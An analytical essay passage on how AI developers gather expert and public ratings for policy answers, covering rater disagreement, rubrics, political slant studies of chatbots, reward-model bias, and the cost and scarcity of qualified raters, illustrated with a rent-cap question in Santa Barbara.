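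The model also matched experts far more often on some criteria than on others. Agreement averaged 36 percent on technical validity and 33 percent on how specific the proposal was, but only 6 percent on whether the product met a real need and 4 percent on innovativeness. The researchers' explanation is that a reader can judge the first two from the text, while the others require outside knowledge or values. Market size doesn't fit this explanation well, because judging it clearly requires outside knowledge, yet agreement still reached 34 percent. If the explanation applies to an answer about rent caps, experts' marks for clarity should be easier to predict than their marks for feasibility. That seems likely, but this study is weak evidence for it.

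### The same data, different conclusions

Policy experts also disagree about what the research shows, even when they have the same data. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams of social scientists the same international survey and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. The organisers promised the teams co-authorship whatever they found, so nobody gained by producing a striking result. Among the participants, 83 percent had taught data analysis and 70 percent had published on the topic or a relevant method.

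The teams produced 1,253 estimates. A little more than half were statistically indistinguishable from zero, about a quarter showed that immigration reduced support, and 17 percent showed that it increased support. The teams also had to say what they concluded. Some gave separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, which made 89 in all:

| Conclusion | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the hypothesis | 54 | 61% |
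| Support the hypothesis | 23 | 26% |
| The data cannot test it | 12 | 13% |

Two conclusions drawn at random from the 89 would match only 45 percent of the time. If a government consulted three at random, at least two would reject the hypothesis in 66 percent of cases. Ke and colleagues' contest and the psychiatrist study also used three experts each.

Breznau and colleagues found no significant link between a team's results and its expertise in the topic or in statistics. They recorded 107 decisions that several teams had made, such as which countries to include, but these decisions and the researchers' characteristics left 95 percent of the variation in the estimates unexplained. Teams with similar estimates also drew different conclusions. These findings are direct evidence against the second premise, but everyone in the study was a researcher, so it doesn't show how experts compare with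 the public.

The sociologist Per Engzell thinks the result looks worse than it is. In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, Engzell (2023) points out that the teams were really testing several hypotheses, because the survey had six questions about different policies and the organisers supplied two measures of immigration. Most of the estimates were close to zero, as in an earlier study of the same question, and much of the variation was between estimates from the same team. He also doubts that the data could answer a causal question. In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) answer that they wanted to reproduce a common situation, in which researchers have a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it, rather than find the best possible test.

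Engzell's points make the spread of estimates less alarming, but they don't help someone who has to act on the conclusions. A council that asks "Do rent caps work?" is at least as vague as the organisers were. One expert may answer about rents in the capped flats and another about the supply of housing, so that one says yes and the other says no.

The same experiment does not clearly show that politics explains the split. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, used it to argue that researchers' views on immigration had influenced their results. But Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, traced the finding to a coding error that effectively excluded 80 data points from four teams. Once they corrected the error, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

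If vagueness is the problem, a more precise question should help. Huntington-Klein and Portner (2025), in *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, tested this with 146 teams. The teams estimated how a US programme for people who had come to the country illegally as children affected their chances of working full-time. Each team did the task three times, with less freedom each time:

| Round | What the organisers fixed | Range of the middle half of the estimates |
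|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question and the source of the data | 3.1 percentage points |
| 2 | Also the groups to compare | 4.0 percentage points |
| 3 | Also the cleaned data | 2.4 percentage points |

The spread of estimates grew in the second round, largely because some teams didn't follow the prescribed comparison. In the third round it was about a quarter smaller than in the first, but the fall in variance wasn't statistically significant. Neither review by other teams nor the researchers' experience made a difference to the reported effects. Even with the same question, groups and cleaned data, expert economists produced noticeably different estimates of one policy's effect.

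### When agreement is evidence

The third premise is that agreement among knowledgeable people shows they are right. It fails when they share a mistake, as the five raters did when they missed the referendum petition.

Housing experts can easily share mistakes too, since they attend the same conferences and read the same studies. Suppose their errors in forecasting how many flats landlords will withdraw have a correlation of ρ. The average forecast of n such experts is then only as precise as the average of this many independent ones:

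n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between experts' errors is 0.3, ten experts provide as much information as 2.7 independent ones, and a hundred provide as much as 3.3. After the first few, adding an expert who uses different evidence helps more than adding several who use the same evidence.

Experts can also agree on a forecast in a field where experts forecast poorly. Expert A in the psychiatrist study said that psychiatrists predict suicide risk with only 54 percent accuracy, and that it therefore seemed hard to demand much more of an AI.

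Agreement is more convincing when people reach it through different data and methods. Most of the studies in Kholodilin's review found lower rents in controlled flats. To the extent that those studies were independent, they give good support to an expert who tells the council that a cap will hold down rents in the capped flats. The review gives much less support to a confident verdict on whether the cap is worth its side effects. An AI developer could therefore treat expert opinion as close to a correct answer on the first question but not on the second, even though the council will get both answers on the same page of advice.

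### What a shared rubric does to disagreement

Developers often respond to disagreement by giving all the raters the same rubric. *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect this can have. In the study, four language models read 1,260 public comments on a proposed US rule about which foods shops must stock to accept SNAP benefits, the federal food assistance for people on low incomes. Because the readers were not human experts, the study shows more about how a rubric changes the record of a disagreement than about how experts think.

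The models first classified each comment as supporting or opposing the rule, and described its main argument in their own words. On 150 comments that the researchers had labelled themselves, the models classified 93 to 96 percent correctly on average. This figure does not show that the models named very different arguments. A civil servant's picture of what worried the public would therefore have depended on which model's summary they read.

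The researchers then gave the models a rubric of 17 categories, which nutrition experts had developed from the same set of comments:

| How the four models' labels compared | Own words | Expert rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Same theme | 1.4% | 29.9% |
| Two different themes | 13.9% | 49.0% |
| Three or four different themes | 78.3% | 12.4% |
| Disagreement over support or opposition | 6.3% | 8.7% |

Chance explains some of this change, because models with fewer categories to choose from will agree more often at random, but it doesn't explain most of it. The models' choices were about as varied as if there had been five equally common categories. Four models picking at random from five categories would choose three or more different ones 77 percent of the time. With the rubric, the models did so for only 12 percent of comments.

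The rubric didn't make the models equally accurate, however. Their themes matched the researchers' own labels for between 41 and 70 percent of comments, depending on the model. Najera and colleagues conclude that the rubric suppressed the deep disagreement without resolving it. In one example, a convenience-store worker wrote that the required stock would spoil and that the shop also had other customers to serve. When the models described this comment in their own words, one called the problem inventory waste and the others called it a burden or an impact on small businesses. All of these are fair descriptions. If a rubric has a single box for economic effects, every reader can tick it, and the record won't show how their readings differed.

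"Suppressed" is the right word for comments like this one, which make several arguments. But when a comment makes only one argument, the rubric may have corrected a model that had misread it. The study can't distinguish the two cases because each model could give only one main argument per comment. Letting readers select several arguments would have helped.

A rubric that counts any overlap as a match can also make readers seem to agree more than they do. *From Policy Documents to Structured Survey Responses* (Cole, Deschryvere and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o with human respondents who had described innovation policies in six countries. When both chose from a fixed list of 33 groups that a policy might target, they had at least one group in common for 95 percent of policies. But the model picked between five and six groups on average, and people picked between four and five, so random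 choices would have produced a match roughly half the time. When both described the policies' objectives in their own words, GPT-4o itself judged the comparison and found no overlap in 36 percent of the descriptions.

The same thing could happen with the rent-cap answer. If the rubric has experts check whether the answer "considers the effect on housing supply", both might tick yes even though one of them thinks its forecast is absurd. Their measured agreement would go up, but the developer wouldn't learn about the objection to the forecast, which was the most useful feedback that expert had.

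### What rubrics and discussion are good for

Still, a lot of disagreement is worth eliminating. When Breznau's group tried to reproduce the teams' results, they found coding mistakes, and some of the results and conclusions changed after the teams learned of the mistakes. In the first round of Huntington-Klein and Portner's experiment, the teams unintentionally studied different sets of people, and the middle half of their sample sizes spanned 295,187 people. A page of instructions on which groups to compare reduced that range to 29,144.

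Seeing other judgements can help too. Najera and colleagues had one person label 40 of the comments and then showed that person the models' labels. The annotator changed 21 of the 40, and in one case realised that a label about "less-affluent people" had been too narrow. But seeing other labels didn't always increase agreement. After the models were given one another's labels for a short comment about areas with few food shops, the number of different descriptions rose from two to four.

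Jafari and colleagues are sceptical about using more discussion to settle experts' differences. They argue that one expert would have to abandon a defensible approach, and that long discussions can produce conformity instead of better judgement. This worry is fair when experts disagree over standards, but it doesn't justify leaving mistakes uncorrected. Ninety minutes is also not much preparation for eight factors and 360 replies, and they acknowledge that more calibration might have helped.

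A developer can reduce the risk of conformity by storing each expert's marks before any discussion and asking for a reason whenever a mark changes. Having misread the limit is a good reason to change a mark, unlike the fact that the others all gave it a 6. Jafari and colleagues also recommend that experts state their approach before they start, so that each rating remains linked to the standard the expert used.

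Suppose the two housing experts, who gave marks of 6 and 3, do this. The second expert discovers the misreading and raises the mark to 4, then raises it to 5 when the council says it wants a firm recommendation. The experts still disagree about how many flats landlords will withdraw, so the developer records both forecasts and the evidence for each. The second expert might keep the mark at 5 even if the first expert's forecast proved right, because the cap does nothing for people still looking for a home. In that case, the remaining one-point gap is due to a difference in values.

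## Raters' political views and values

Preference judgements rarely isolate a difference in values as clearly as the two housing experts' final marks did. A rater who picks the rent-cap answer over the permits answer may find its analysis sounder, may find it fairer to both sides, or may just want a rent cap.

Raters can easily mistake their agreement with an answer for a judgement that it is sound. Suppose the cap answer omits the risk that landlords will withdraw flats, and the permits answer omits what tenants are to do until the new homes are built. A tenant who wants a cap notices the second gap and marks the permits answer down as incomplete. She is sincere, and right about that gap, but she overlooks an equally serious one in the answer she likes. A landlord makes the opposite mistake. If 60 of 100 raters resemble the tenant and 40 the landlord, the reward model will score the cap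 answer higher, just as it would if 60 of 100 impartial experts had found that answer better argued.

A developer could test for this by planting the same error, such as a wrong figure for the state's rent limit, in both answers. If supporters of the cap catch the error much more often in the permits answer, their politics is affecting what they check.

Raters' political views can legitimately affect their ratings. Answering a question about rents requires weighing some people's interests against others', and a rater who disagrees with that balance is judging a relevant part of the answer. The rating is distorted if that disagreement also lowers the score for factual accuracy.

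### Fair to whom?

Asking raters about fairness instead of preference doesn't solve the problem. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, recruited 7,434 people in the United States and asked each for their own position on four of 20 disputed issues, such as abortion and gun control. Participants then read one AI answer on each issue and rated their agreement with statements such as "I approve of this AI response" and "This AI response is fair". The researchers converted the replies to a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree).

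The questions came from Reddit posts, many of them politically charged. Five companies' models answered them in their usual way. GPT 5.4 also wrote an answer for each side, and a balanced one with a short paragraph for both. Average approval depended on which side of the issue the participant took:

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
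| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Ratings of approval, fairness, bias and inclusion rose and fell together. Stray and colleagues take this as evidence that they measured something stable, which they call ideologically motivated approval. But it makes the ratings less useful to a developer who wants a separate score for each quality. Participants rated the balanced answer as slightly less fair, by 2 percent at most, than an answer that argued only their own side.

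The study also found, encouragingly, that on every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. That is modest approval, closer to the scale's midpoint than to "agree", but it came from people who disagreed about the policy itself. Some cases were harder than the averages suggest. On abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26 percent when GPT added the opposing case to their own, and one participant rejected a balanced answer on school vouchers because they thought the issue didn't have two sides.

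### The slant that both parties see

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked Americans directly whether AI answers were slanted. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and showed respondents the answers in pairs, without the models' names. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 people.

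*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that participants saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a milder one in the models of seven. Participants perceived four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's, which they rated as about neutral on average.

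The Democrats' ratings suggest that people can notice a lean towards their own party, at least when they are asked to look for one. If raters had merely called whatever they disliked slanted, Democrats should have seen a slant to the right.

The researchers also instructed the models to be neutral. People, particularly Republicans, then saw less slant, and Harrison reports that they found the answers better and more trustworthy. The neutral answers used more words such as "complex" and "balance", so the tone may have improved without the analysis improving. The substance did change in one case. An answer on the death penalty by a Google model gave strong arguments for both sides, while one by an Alibaba model had argued for abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. But adding "this is a complex issue" to the cap answer might also make it seem less slanted, even though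 it would still omit the risk of landlords withdrawing flats.

Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* (2025) describes a later run with models released by late summer 2025, in which raters perceived Grok as leaning furthest left. In the newer study by Stray and colleagues, both sides approved of a later version of Grok almost equally. The two studies used different questions and measures, so the difference may not be due entirely to changes in Grok, but a model's measured lean evidently doesn't stay the same for long.

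Hall also reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher marks for quality to answers rated as unslanted, and concludes that people don't want an AI that echoes their views. This seems to conflict with the table above, where both sides preferred answers that argued their case. One explanation is that people don't see answers they agree with as slanted. If so, a preference for unslanted answers could be hard to distinguish from a preference for answers on the rater's own side.

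### From a group of raters to a reward model

How lopsided would a group of raters have to be before training favoured one side? The approval figures allow a rough estimate. If a share p of raters takes the liberal side, the average approval of three of the GPT answers is:

- Balanced: 0.69p + 0.68(1 − p)
- Default: 0.72p + 0.60(1 − p)
- Liberal side only: 0.75p + 0.47(1 − p)

The balanced answer scores highest until about 73 percent of raters are liberal. The default answer then overtakes it, and the purely liberal answer overtakes both at about 81 percent. The purely conservative answer overtakes the balanced one when about 78 percent of raters are conservative. So a moderately unrepresentative group of raters need not produce a partisan model, provided the developer samples a balanced answer for them to choose. If raters must choose between the two one-sided answers, a bare majority of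 either camp decides the result.

In 2024, Suyash Fulay and colleagues reported that reward models trained on standard preference datasets leaned left, as did reward models they trained on datasets meant to teach truthfulness. The second result makes it hard to attribute the lean to raters' partisan preferences alone. True statements in the truthfulness datasets might correlate with left-leaning positions, perhaps because of the topics the compilers chose.

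A political lean in a finished chatbot is even harder to trace to raters. Hall lists the model's training texts, the instructions given during reinforcement learning and the company's own policies as possible sources. The test itself can also add to the apparent lean. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a repeat of a Washington Post test that counted how often ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments. That share fell to 62 percent without the 30-word limit on answers, which left little room for opposing arguments, and to 34 percent without any of the newspaper's general instructions.

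### What interest groups really wrote

Researchers can avoid asking raters for opinions by comparing a model's answers with what affected people have written. US federal agencies must invite comments on proposed rules. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million such comments from 2016 to 2026 and tested five models on 558 sets of proposed rules.

Language models first split the rules into separate provisions and the comments into separate claims. The tested models then wrote claims about the same rules. For each of these, the researchers retrieved the three most similar real claims, and GPT-4o mini labelled each pair as the same, related, opposing or different. They calculated a model's agreement with a group, such as labour unions, as:

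same / (same + opposing)

If a model's answers match the unions' position on four points and the opposite position on six, its agreement is 0.40. The figure excludes points that don't appear in the model's answers.

| Source of the claims | Highest agreement | Lowest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Government, 0.68 | Labour unions, 0.38 |
| GPT-5 mini | Government, 0.65 | Labour unions, 0.48 |
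| GPT-5 | Industry, 0.68 | Labour unions, 0.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Government, 0.47 | Labour unions, 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Government, 0.68 | Expert organisations, 0.40 |
| Human commenters | Individuals, 0.86 | Advocacy groups, 0.71 |

The last row compares randomly chosen commenters with others writing about the same rules. Their overall agreement was 0.75, against 0.43 to 0.66 for the models. This comparison is important because low agreement with unions might only show that unions hold unpopular positions. Spangher and colleagues say that they do: other commenters also agreed with unions less than with any other group, but models agreed with them less still. (Their summary table has advocacy groups last for human commenters, perhaps because it leaves out groups with fewer than ten pairs.)

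The gap between the most and least favoured groups is 7 points for GPT-5, compared with 30 for GPT-4o mini. All five models are now old, so the results are a poor guide to how much current models favour government or industry.

The task also makes it harder to tell whether the models took sides. According to the appendix, they had to predict the claims that commenters would make, so a model that wrote the opposite of a union's claim may have made a poor prediction rather than a recommendation against the union.

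In a blind check of the automatic labels, a person agreed with the automatic judge on 87 percent of 52 pairs of claims (kappa 0.80). The gap for unions remained after the researchers allowed for the agency, the judge and how similar the texts were. A broader check of eleven steps is weaker than the main text suggests. The main text mentions 50 labels for each step, but the appendix describes about ten, all checked by one person who could see the model's label.

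About three quarters of the unions' claims were about safety, compared with 6 percent of the models'. Sixty percent of GPT-5 mini's claims were about procedure, compared with 16 percent of people's, and arguments from experience were almost absent. Without role-play instructions, only 18 to 30 percent of the models' claims matched anything a commenter said. Telling a model to write as a union mostly made it write more. It changed agreement with unions by only a few points for the GPT models and by 10 to 18 points for the Llama models. Giving GPT-5 evidence from comments on other rules helped more, raising its share of matching claims from 18.1 to 24.7 percent.

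Santa Barbara's council would therefore probably learn more by giving a model letters from local tenants than by telling it to think like a tenant. The letters might describe repairs that landlords stopped making after the rent freeze, which a rater who had never rented there wouldn't know to look for. But Spangher and colleagues don't claim that the commenters were right, so a match with a union's claim shows only that an answer covers the union's concern.

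### How OpenAI and Anthropic test for bias

Stray and colleagues note that the White House demanded "ideologically neutral" AI from all government contractors in July 2025. Hall wrote later that year that the administration had not yet explained how to define or measure ideological bias. OpenAI published its own test in October, and Anthropic published one in November.

OpenAI and Anthropic both give their models a fixed set of political prompts and have a language model score the replies. OpenAI's grader checks for five kinds of bias, including one-sided coverage and political opinions that the model presents as its own. Anthropic's test pairs requests from opposing sides, such as essays for and against the same policy, and compares how well the model helps with each. Anthropic later included results on even-handedness, opposing perspectives and refusals in the system card for Claude Opus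 4.5, the technical report published with the model.

These tests are easy to repeat, and Anthropic released its materials for others to use. Hall, who discloses that he is a paid adviser to Meta on unrelated matters, calls the tests serious work but objects that each company uses its own model as the judge. A model with a political slant may fail to detect it, and his group found that models' ratings of slant often differed from people's.

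Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) report in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* that the models they tested correctly identified 19.2 percent of far-left content but only 2.0 percent of far-right content, and often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning. A grader that made the same errors could find a left-wing slant in a fair answer about rents and miss an extreme right-wing one. This doesn't show that OpenAI's or Anthropic's graders have the same fault, but either company could check by having people on the left and the right rate a sample of the replies its grader has scored.

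A test for left or right slant misses other differences between models. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations*, gave several models the same rubric for analysing AI policies. Grok tended to put more than 70 percent of the weight on one aspect of a bill, such as national security, while ChatGPT and Claude were more than twice as likely to recognise several aims. A model that discussed a rent cap only as a matter of housing supply might pass a test for partisanship and still leave out much of what the council has to decide.

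### When the evidence favours one side

In February 2024, someone asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more. Gemini replied that it was up to each person to decide. Google quickly fixed this. Hall uses the case to show that an answer can be neutral without being true. A rent cap is a less absurd example.

Stray and colleagues define a neutral answer by the approval it gets from each side, s₁ and s₂. They first discard any answer that another one beats with one side without doing worse with the other. From the rest, they choose the answer with the smallest gap:

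|s₁ − s₂|

Suppose one answer accurately reports that most studies in Kholodilin's review found lower rents in capped flats, and its average approval is 0.74 among supporters of the cap and 0.58 among opponents. A second answer inaccurately says that the evidence on capped flats is evenly split, and its approval is 0.66 among supporters and 0.65 among opponents. Supporters prefer the first answer and opponents prefer the second. The gap between the two groups is 0.16 for the accurate answer and 0.01 for the inaccurate one, so a rule that treats the answer with the smaller gap as neutral selects the inaccurate one. Choosing the answer with the higher minimum approval would do the same.

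Stray and colleagues acknowledge that approval isn't truth, and they deliberately chose issues that depend on values. They still expect their rule to encourage accuracy, because people will object to misleading claims from the other side. That is plausible where raters know the evidence. For example, a tenants' lawyer who had read the review would mark down the second answer, lowering its approval among supporters of the cap. But few raters will have read a review of more than a hundred studies. The researchers leave the question to future work. Harrison quotes Hall's suspicion that people may see bias even in a plain, factual tone.

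The council would do better to have someone check the facts first, and then have the two sides rate only the answers that passed. An answer could state plainly that caps usually lower rents in capped flats, and leave open whether this justifies higher rents elsewhere. It is difficult to decide which questions the evidence has settled. Hall thinks this is enormously hard, and he doesn't want a small group of experts to decide it for everyone.

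### Whose judgement should count

The case for experts is strongest on questions of fact and weakest on values. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, illustrate what can happen when someone judges other people's interests for them. They had language models vote on policies on behalf of 100 invented Americans. As a delegate, the model predicted how each person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated on a scale from 0 to 100 how well each option would serve the person. In one version, it combined short-term and long-term benefits:

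U = α × short-term benefit + (1 − α) × long-term benefit

Suppose a tenant would get 80 in the short term and 40 in the long term with a rent cap, and 30 and 60 without one. With equal weights, the cap scores 60 and no cap scores 45. If the short term counts for a fifth, the cap scores 48 and no cap scores 54. The trustee's vote depends on the weighting α, which is a value judgement, and on forecasts that may contain other value judgements.

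When the trustees gave more weight to the long term, their votes moved towards expert opinion on subjects where experts largely agree, such as carbon emissions. On contested policies, their votes moved towards the model's default position. Support for more immigration, for instance, rose from 59 percent to 92 percent. The models' defaults already matched expert opinion on every consensus issue, so the votes may have moved towards those defaults in both cases. A human expert's values could affect ratings in the same way, for example when an economist rates a rent cap by what is good for tenants in the long run.

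Hall would rather base a model's default worldview on the judgement of ordinary Americans, because contested political questions have no correct answer and the public is unlikely to trust companies that grade themselves. A representative sample keeps the politics of whoever signs up for rating work from determining the result. But a national sample contains few people who know Santa Barbara or would live with the consequences, and people's fairness ratings depend heavily on whose side an answer takes. Neutrality as judged by the public can also favour the status quo, as Hall concedes.

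Affected groups know things that others miss, as the unions' comments about safety show, but the best-organised groups may dominate. Spangher and colleagues cite the legal scholar Wendy Wagner's argument that industry and law firms dominate rulemaking by framing their comments in the technical and legal terms that agencies have to address. Some affected people also belong to no group. A family that would move to Santa Barbara if it could find a flat has as much at stake as a current tenant, but no association represents it and AI developers wouldn't know to hire its members as raters.

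The remaining option is to let the user judge, in this case the council. The council asked the question, and voters can remove its members if they dislike the result. Letting the user judge respects that authority, but it also rewards flattery. Council members who already favour a cap may give high marks to an answer that confirms their view and leaves out the risk of a referendum. The residents who would be harmed by that mistake don't get to rate the answer.

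Experts, tenants, landlords and the council can each judge part of the answer, but none of them has a good claim to judge all of it. People with the relevant expertise can check the facts and forecasts. Tenants and landlords can say whether the answer states their own case properly, which is a better question to ask them than whether it is fair. The council can decide how much weight each interest deserves. Harmon and Santamaria, the two councillors who disagreed about exempting Section 8 homes, could each have said whether an answer described her position correctly, and they didn't need a rater to choose between them.

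## The shortage of qualified raters, and automatic graders as a substitute

There may be very few people qualified to check the facts and forecasts in an answer about rent caps. To check the whole answer, a rater would have to know housing economics and California law, which binds Santa Barbara's council. She would also have to understand research methods well enough to see why comparing old controlled buildings with new exempt ones can mislead. Her legal knowledge would have to be current, since a petition put the cap on hold within weeks of the vote.

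Each of these requirements shrinks the pool. To use invented proportions, suppose a recruiter lists 10,000 policy specialists, and one in 20 knows housing, one in ten knows California's rules, one in four can judge a comparison study, and one in three has followed the news from Santa Barbara. If these traits were unrelated, about four people would have all of them. The real number would probably be higher, because people who work on housing in California are more likely to follow a local fight over rents, but it would still be a tiny part of the 10,000.

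A developer can partly get around the shortage of qualified raters by splitting each answer among several people. Any Californian housing lawyer can check the state limit, and an economist in another country can check the forecast. But nobody may check how the parts fit together. The economist might approve a forecast that assumes the cap starts in January, and the lawyer might approve the paragraph about the petition, without either noticing that the petition undermines the forecast.

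### What developers pay for expertise

Developers usually find experts through recruiting firms. Mercor places tens of thousands of them in part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) names Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing as similar companies. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, CNN, February 2026) cites an analyst's estimate that the industry is worth at least $17 billion. Experts now make up 30 percent of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by PYMNTS.

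Advertised pay varies a great deal between fields:

| Work | Advertised pay per hour |
|---|---|
| Civil rights attorney | up to $400 |
| Psychiatry specialist | up to $350 |
| Condensed matter physicist | $170 |
| Software engineer | up to $120 |
| Public-sector policy consultant | $60–120 |
| Economist with a doctorate | $65–90 |
| Government and public policy expert | $50–60 |
| Political analyst | $42–60 |
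| Evaluator of AI-written policy reports | $40–60 |
| Generalist who checks AI search results | $50 |

The rates for attorneys, physicists and software engineers come from the Bloomberg report, and those for psychiatry and generalists from CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*. The others come from five Mercor advertisements: *Public Sector Consultant* (2026), *Economics Expert (PhD)*, *Government & Public Policy Expert*, *Political Analyst* and *Public Policy Evaluator*. Mercor's *Civic and Public Administration Expert* instead offers about $850 to $1,000 per completed task, so the hourly rate depends on how long a task takes.

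Most of these policy rates are well below the average of $105 an hour that Mercor reported to CBS News. Mercor also pays poets $150 an hour, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*. The low policy rates are odd if policy specialists are scarce, because scarcity should push pay up.

One explanation is that many people meet the advertised requirements. For the $50–60 job, Mercor asks for three years' experience in government, public policy or regulatory affairs, and prefers but doesn't require a relevant degree. Someone who has spent three years managing federal grants would qualify. Mercor says it matches people to tasks that fit their expertise, but that can only work if people with the needed expertise have applied. Another explanation is that developers don't order much policy work. Foody, Mercor's chief executive, told Gold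 that Mercor hires the most experts in software engineering, followed by finance, medicine and law.

Low pay for policy specialists in general therefore doesn't show that there are plenty of raters for Santa Barbara's question, and neither do the companies' claims about their size. Scale AI's *The human experts behind frontier AI* advertises "millions of experts" in more than 370 fields but gives no number for its "Law & Policy" category. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* cites an interview in the magazine Fast Company in which Foody said that demand for experts is three to four times what Mercor can supply. He sells experts' time, so he has a reason to stress scarcity, and he was talking about all fields together.

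### The price of an hour's reading

If a developer wants 30,000 comparisons of long policy reports, each takes an hour, and raters cost $150 an hour, the bill is:

- One rater per comparison: 30,000 × 1 × $150 = $4.5 million
- Three raters per comparison: 30,000 × 3 × $150 = $13.5 million

By contrast, 30,000 five-minute judgements at $20 an hour cost $50,000, a ninetieth of the cost of having an expert spend an hour on each comparison. The experts' higher pay multiplies the cost by 7.5 and the longer reading time multiplies it by 12, so a developer would save more by limiting experts to five minutes per comparison, which would cost $375,000, than by giving cheaper raters the full hour, which would cost $600,000. This incentive is unfortunate because an expert can't check a long report in five minutes either.

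The illustration is expensive for policy work. At the $40 to $60 an hour that Mercor advertises for evaluating AI-written policy reports, one rater per comparison would cost $1.2 to $1.8 million. Large developers can afford either version. According to Dagens PS, Mercor pays its experts more than $4 million a day, so even the $13.5 million project would cost less than Mercor pays them in four days. Finding enough qualified raters is harder, because three raters per comparison means 90,000 hours of reading, or about 94 people working 20 hours a week for 48 weeks, and each of them should know the subject and the place their questions are about.

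Academic researchers have much less money, and Ke and colleagues kept their contest between models and scholars small because expert review was costly.

### More questions or more raters

With a fixed number of hours, researchers have to choose between covering more questions and using more raters. Say that raters compare two models by marking how much better the first model's answer is. The marks vary because the first model does better on some questions than on others, because some raters like its style more than others do, and because each mark contains some error of its own. If k raters each mark the same n questions, the variance of the average mark is:

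σ²(questions) / n + σ²(raters) / k + σ²(error) / (n × k)

Adding questions shrinks the first term but not the second. Adding raters shrinks the second but not the first. Suppose the standard deviations are 1 point for questions, 0.5 for raters and 1 for error. Five hundred hours of judging could then produce any of these results:

| Questions | Raters | Division of work | Standard error of the average |
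|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | One rater marks everything | 0.50 |
| 100 | 5 | Every rater marks every question | 0.25 |
| 20 | 25 | Every rater marks every question | 0.25 |
| 500 | 25 | Each rater marks 20 different questions | 0.12 |

With a single rater, nearly all of the uncertainty comes from that person's taste, and the standard error would still be 0.50 even if they marked 50,000 questions. With 20 questions and 25 raters, most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of questions, because a set of 20 can easily include too many on which one model happens to be strong.

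The last design is by far the most precise, although only one person sees each question, which supports InstructGPT's use of one contractor per comparison. But the design doesn't let a developer measure agreement between raters, so it would be sensible to give a few questions to several raters. The design also needs 25 qualified people, and there may be only four for a narrow question.

### Four experts and 21,000 questions

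Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyLLM*, built a test of how well models understand Chinese and American policy documents. It contains about 21,000 questions, and five doctoral candidates in public policy, law and computational social science led the checking. The researchers also asked four outside experts to review 120 questions, or about 0.6 percent of the total. Two of these experts were also doctoral candidates, and the others were a professor of computational social science and a senior sociology researcher.

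The experts found 96.1 percent of the reference answers correct in a sample of 120, which gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 91 to 98 percent. If the sample represents the whole test, between about 350 and 1,900 of the reference answers are wrong. The experts also agreed well with one another (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86), but only about whether a question tested memory, understanding or application. This doesn't show that they would agree on the quality of a policy answer.

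One of the published examples is ambiguous in a way that a reviewer might catch. It asks how much a local government pays when a $2 million disaster-relief project has an 80 percent federal share and its cost rises by 1.91 percent. The reference answer is $7,640, which is the local share of the increase alone. The local share of the whole project would be $407,640. Someone who had worked on grants would probably have asked which amount the question meant.

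Few of these questions ask for advice, so most have an answer that a reviewer can look up. Experts would need much longer to check each item if it were a full page on whether to cap rents.

### Interests and influence

The people who know most about a local rent rule often work for someone with a stake in it. Mercor welcomes applicants from trade associations, advocacy organisations and companies' government affairs teams. Its advertisement doesn't mention a check for conflicts of interest, though Mercor may carry one out later. A lobbyist for landlords could rate the permits answer highly because her members would benefit from it, while sincerely believing she was judging the evidence.

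Excluding everyone with an interest would be a mistake, since a landlords' association probably knows better than most academics how its members respond to a cap. A developer could have raters declare their interests, store the declarations with the marks, and use interested raters only for claims that someone else can verify. The lobbyist could check the account of the state limit but shouldn't decide how many points the rubric gives for protecting landlords' income. Outsiders would struggle to find out whether a developer did any of this. CBS News reports that the advertisements typically don't name the AI developer and that the workers have to sign non-disclosure agreements.

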